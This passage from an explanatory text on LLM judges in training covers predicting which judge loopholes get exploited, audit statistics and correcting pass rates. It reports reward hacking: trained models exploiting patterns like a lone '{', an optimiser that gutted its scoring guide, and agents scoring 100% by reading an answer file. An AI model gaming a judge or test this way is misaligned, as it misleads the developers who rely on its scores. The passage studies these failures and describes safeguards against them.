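A penalty for moving away from the starting model, or a limit on the number of steps, gives the generator less opportunity to find false positives, but it also limits real improvement. In the kitchen example, stronger optimisation raised the share of good kitchens to 15% at most, so stopping early would have avoided a misleading reward but not produced a better generator. Stopping at the peak helps when quality rises and then falls, as in the mathematics experiment. Rentschler and Roberts could find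 the peak because they had the correct answers. With only the judge's score, which was still rising, they would have had no reason to stop.

A developer may be able to predict which flaw training will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare mathematical answers with a reference. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such pattern, they calculated

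exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge passes

The result is the expected number of false rewards per step at the start of training. In the kitchen example, suppose 2% of kitchens are too dark to see and the judge passes half of them, while 0.1% have melted chairs and the judge passes 90% of those. With 256 kitchens per step, dark kitchens would produce about 2.6 false rewards per step and melted chairs about 0.2. The model being trained would probably learn to make dark kitchens first, even though the judge is more likely to pass a kitchen with melted chairs.

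In all 12 main runs where training exploited a pattern, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread within 300 steps. The time until a pattern spread was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, so exposure can also help estimate how soon to check for exploitation. Measuring how often the patterns occur required about 5% as many outputs as a training run.

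A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. On hard problems, training exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) did find that more accurate judges were fooled less badly by the end of training (a correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of judge and trained model), but accuracy had no clear effect on how soon the exploitation began.

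Training exploited a pattern in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. When real successes are rare, a false pass is often the only reward in its group and therefore has a large advantage. So it may be safer to start with specifications that the generator already meets fairly often, though this postpones learning the hard ones.

The method has limits. Lyu and colleagues deliberately made the patterns more common before training because they were too rare in the original model to take hold. Developers can also measure only the patterns they think of, and exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In some runs, a pattern that the judge passed more often later replaced the first one. Blocking a known flaw isn't enough either, because in all four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, the model learned to exploit another.

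### Human audits

In an audit, people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly passed 1% of failures, the chance of finding no false passes among 300 known failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below about 1%. If there are no false passes among n known failures, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

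A false positive rate of 1% is less reassuring when successes are rare. At that rate, the kitchen judge would pass 99 bad kitchens and 90 good ones, for a precision of 48%. To show that precision is at least 90%, the audit would have to put the false positive rate below about 0.1%, which would require testing the judge on about 3,000 bad kitchens without a single false pass.

Checking passed items directly takes less work. A random sample of 100 gives the judge's precision to within about 10 percentage points. But this sample doesn't measure how many good items the judge rejects, and neither kind of audit remains valid once training has changed the outputs.

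Instructions tuned on a small sample can fit that sample better than other cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example from another field, in which a language model rated directories of program code from 1 to 5. After Wahi tuned the model's instructions on 15 directories, its ratings exactly matched the human ratings for 80% of them, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

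Part of the drop may be disagreement between two models, because people labelled only those 15, and another model, adjusted to agree with the human labels, labelled the other 39. But a judge generally looks better than it is on the sample used to choose its instructions, so the audit needs items that played no part in that choice.

Wahi also used language models to improve the instructions automatically. In one early run, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, and the software silently entered a 3 each time. These 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the broken instructions.

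In Wahi's later system, a language model can approve a change but can't override a mechanical check that rejects it. The system also tests each approved change and reverses it if results get worse. Over about 50 rounds, it reversed six changes the model had approved, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Another of Wahi's safeguards is a test case that agents cannot pass without cheating. In one set of 47 cases, agents scored 100% because they had found a file with the answers, and 68.1% once they could no longer read it. A perfect score on a set that includes an impossible case is a sign of cheating. For scenes, a developer could include a request for an object that the generator cannot produce. Any pass would then be a false positive, and no person would need to label it.

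### Correcting a pass rate

If a developer knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula recovers the real success rate from the observed pass rate. Let θ be the real success rate, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, passes come from both good and bad items:

observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

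θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The formula requires the judge to pass good items more often than bad ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. For the original kitchens, it gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true success rate. The correction makes the reported success rate more accurate but doesn't change which kitchens earn the reward.

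The error rates shift as training changes the mix of kitchens. With systematic errors and β = 0.2, the example gives:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 5.85% | 90.2% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 99.9% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 88.7% |
| Corrected with the rates from before training | 1% | About 100% |
| Corrected with re-estimated rates | 1% | 13.9% |

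A developer who reused the old rates would conclude that nearly every kitchen was good, so people have to label outputs from the trained model to measure the rates again. Even with the new labels, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the estimate by about nine points, because TPR − FPR has fallen from 0.85 to 0.11.

Error rates can differ between models even without such training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. For this judge, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but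 by 14.9 points.

The number of labels needed depends partly on the observed pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which about 200 labelled items narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 10 points. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and the observed pass rate is also 30%, so the corrected rate is zero. The interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. With the same judge and an observed rate of 50%, the paper's formula requires nearly 900 labels, split equally between good and bad items, for an interval of about 10 points.

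The correction can't help when a judge used to detect failures reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in agents that handle transactions in conversation. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch it reported no failures, and only independent human labels could have shown how many there were.
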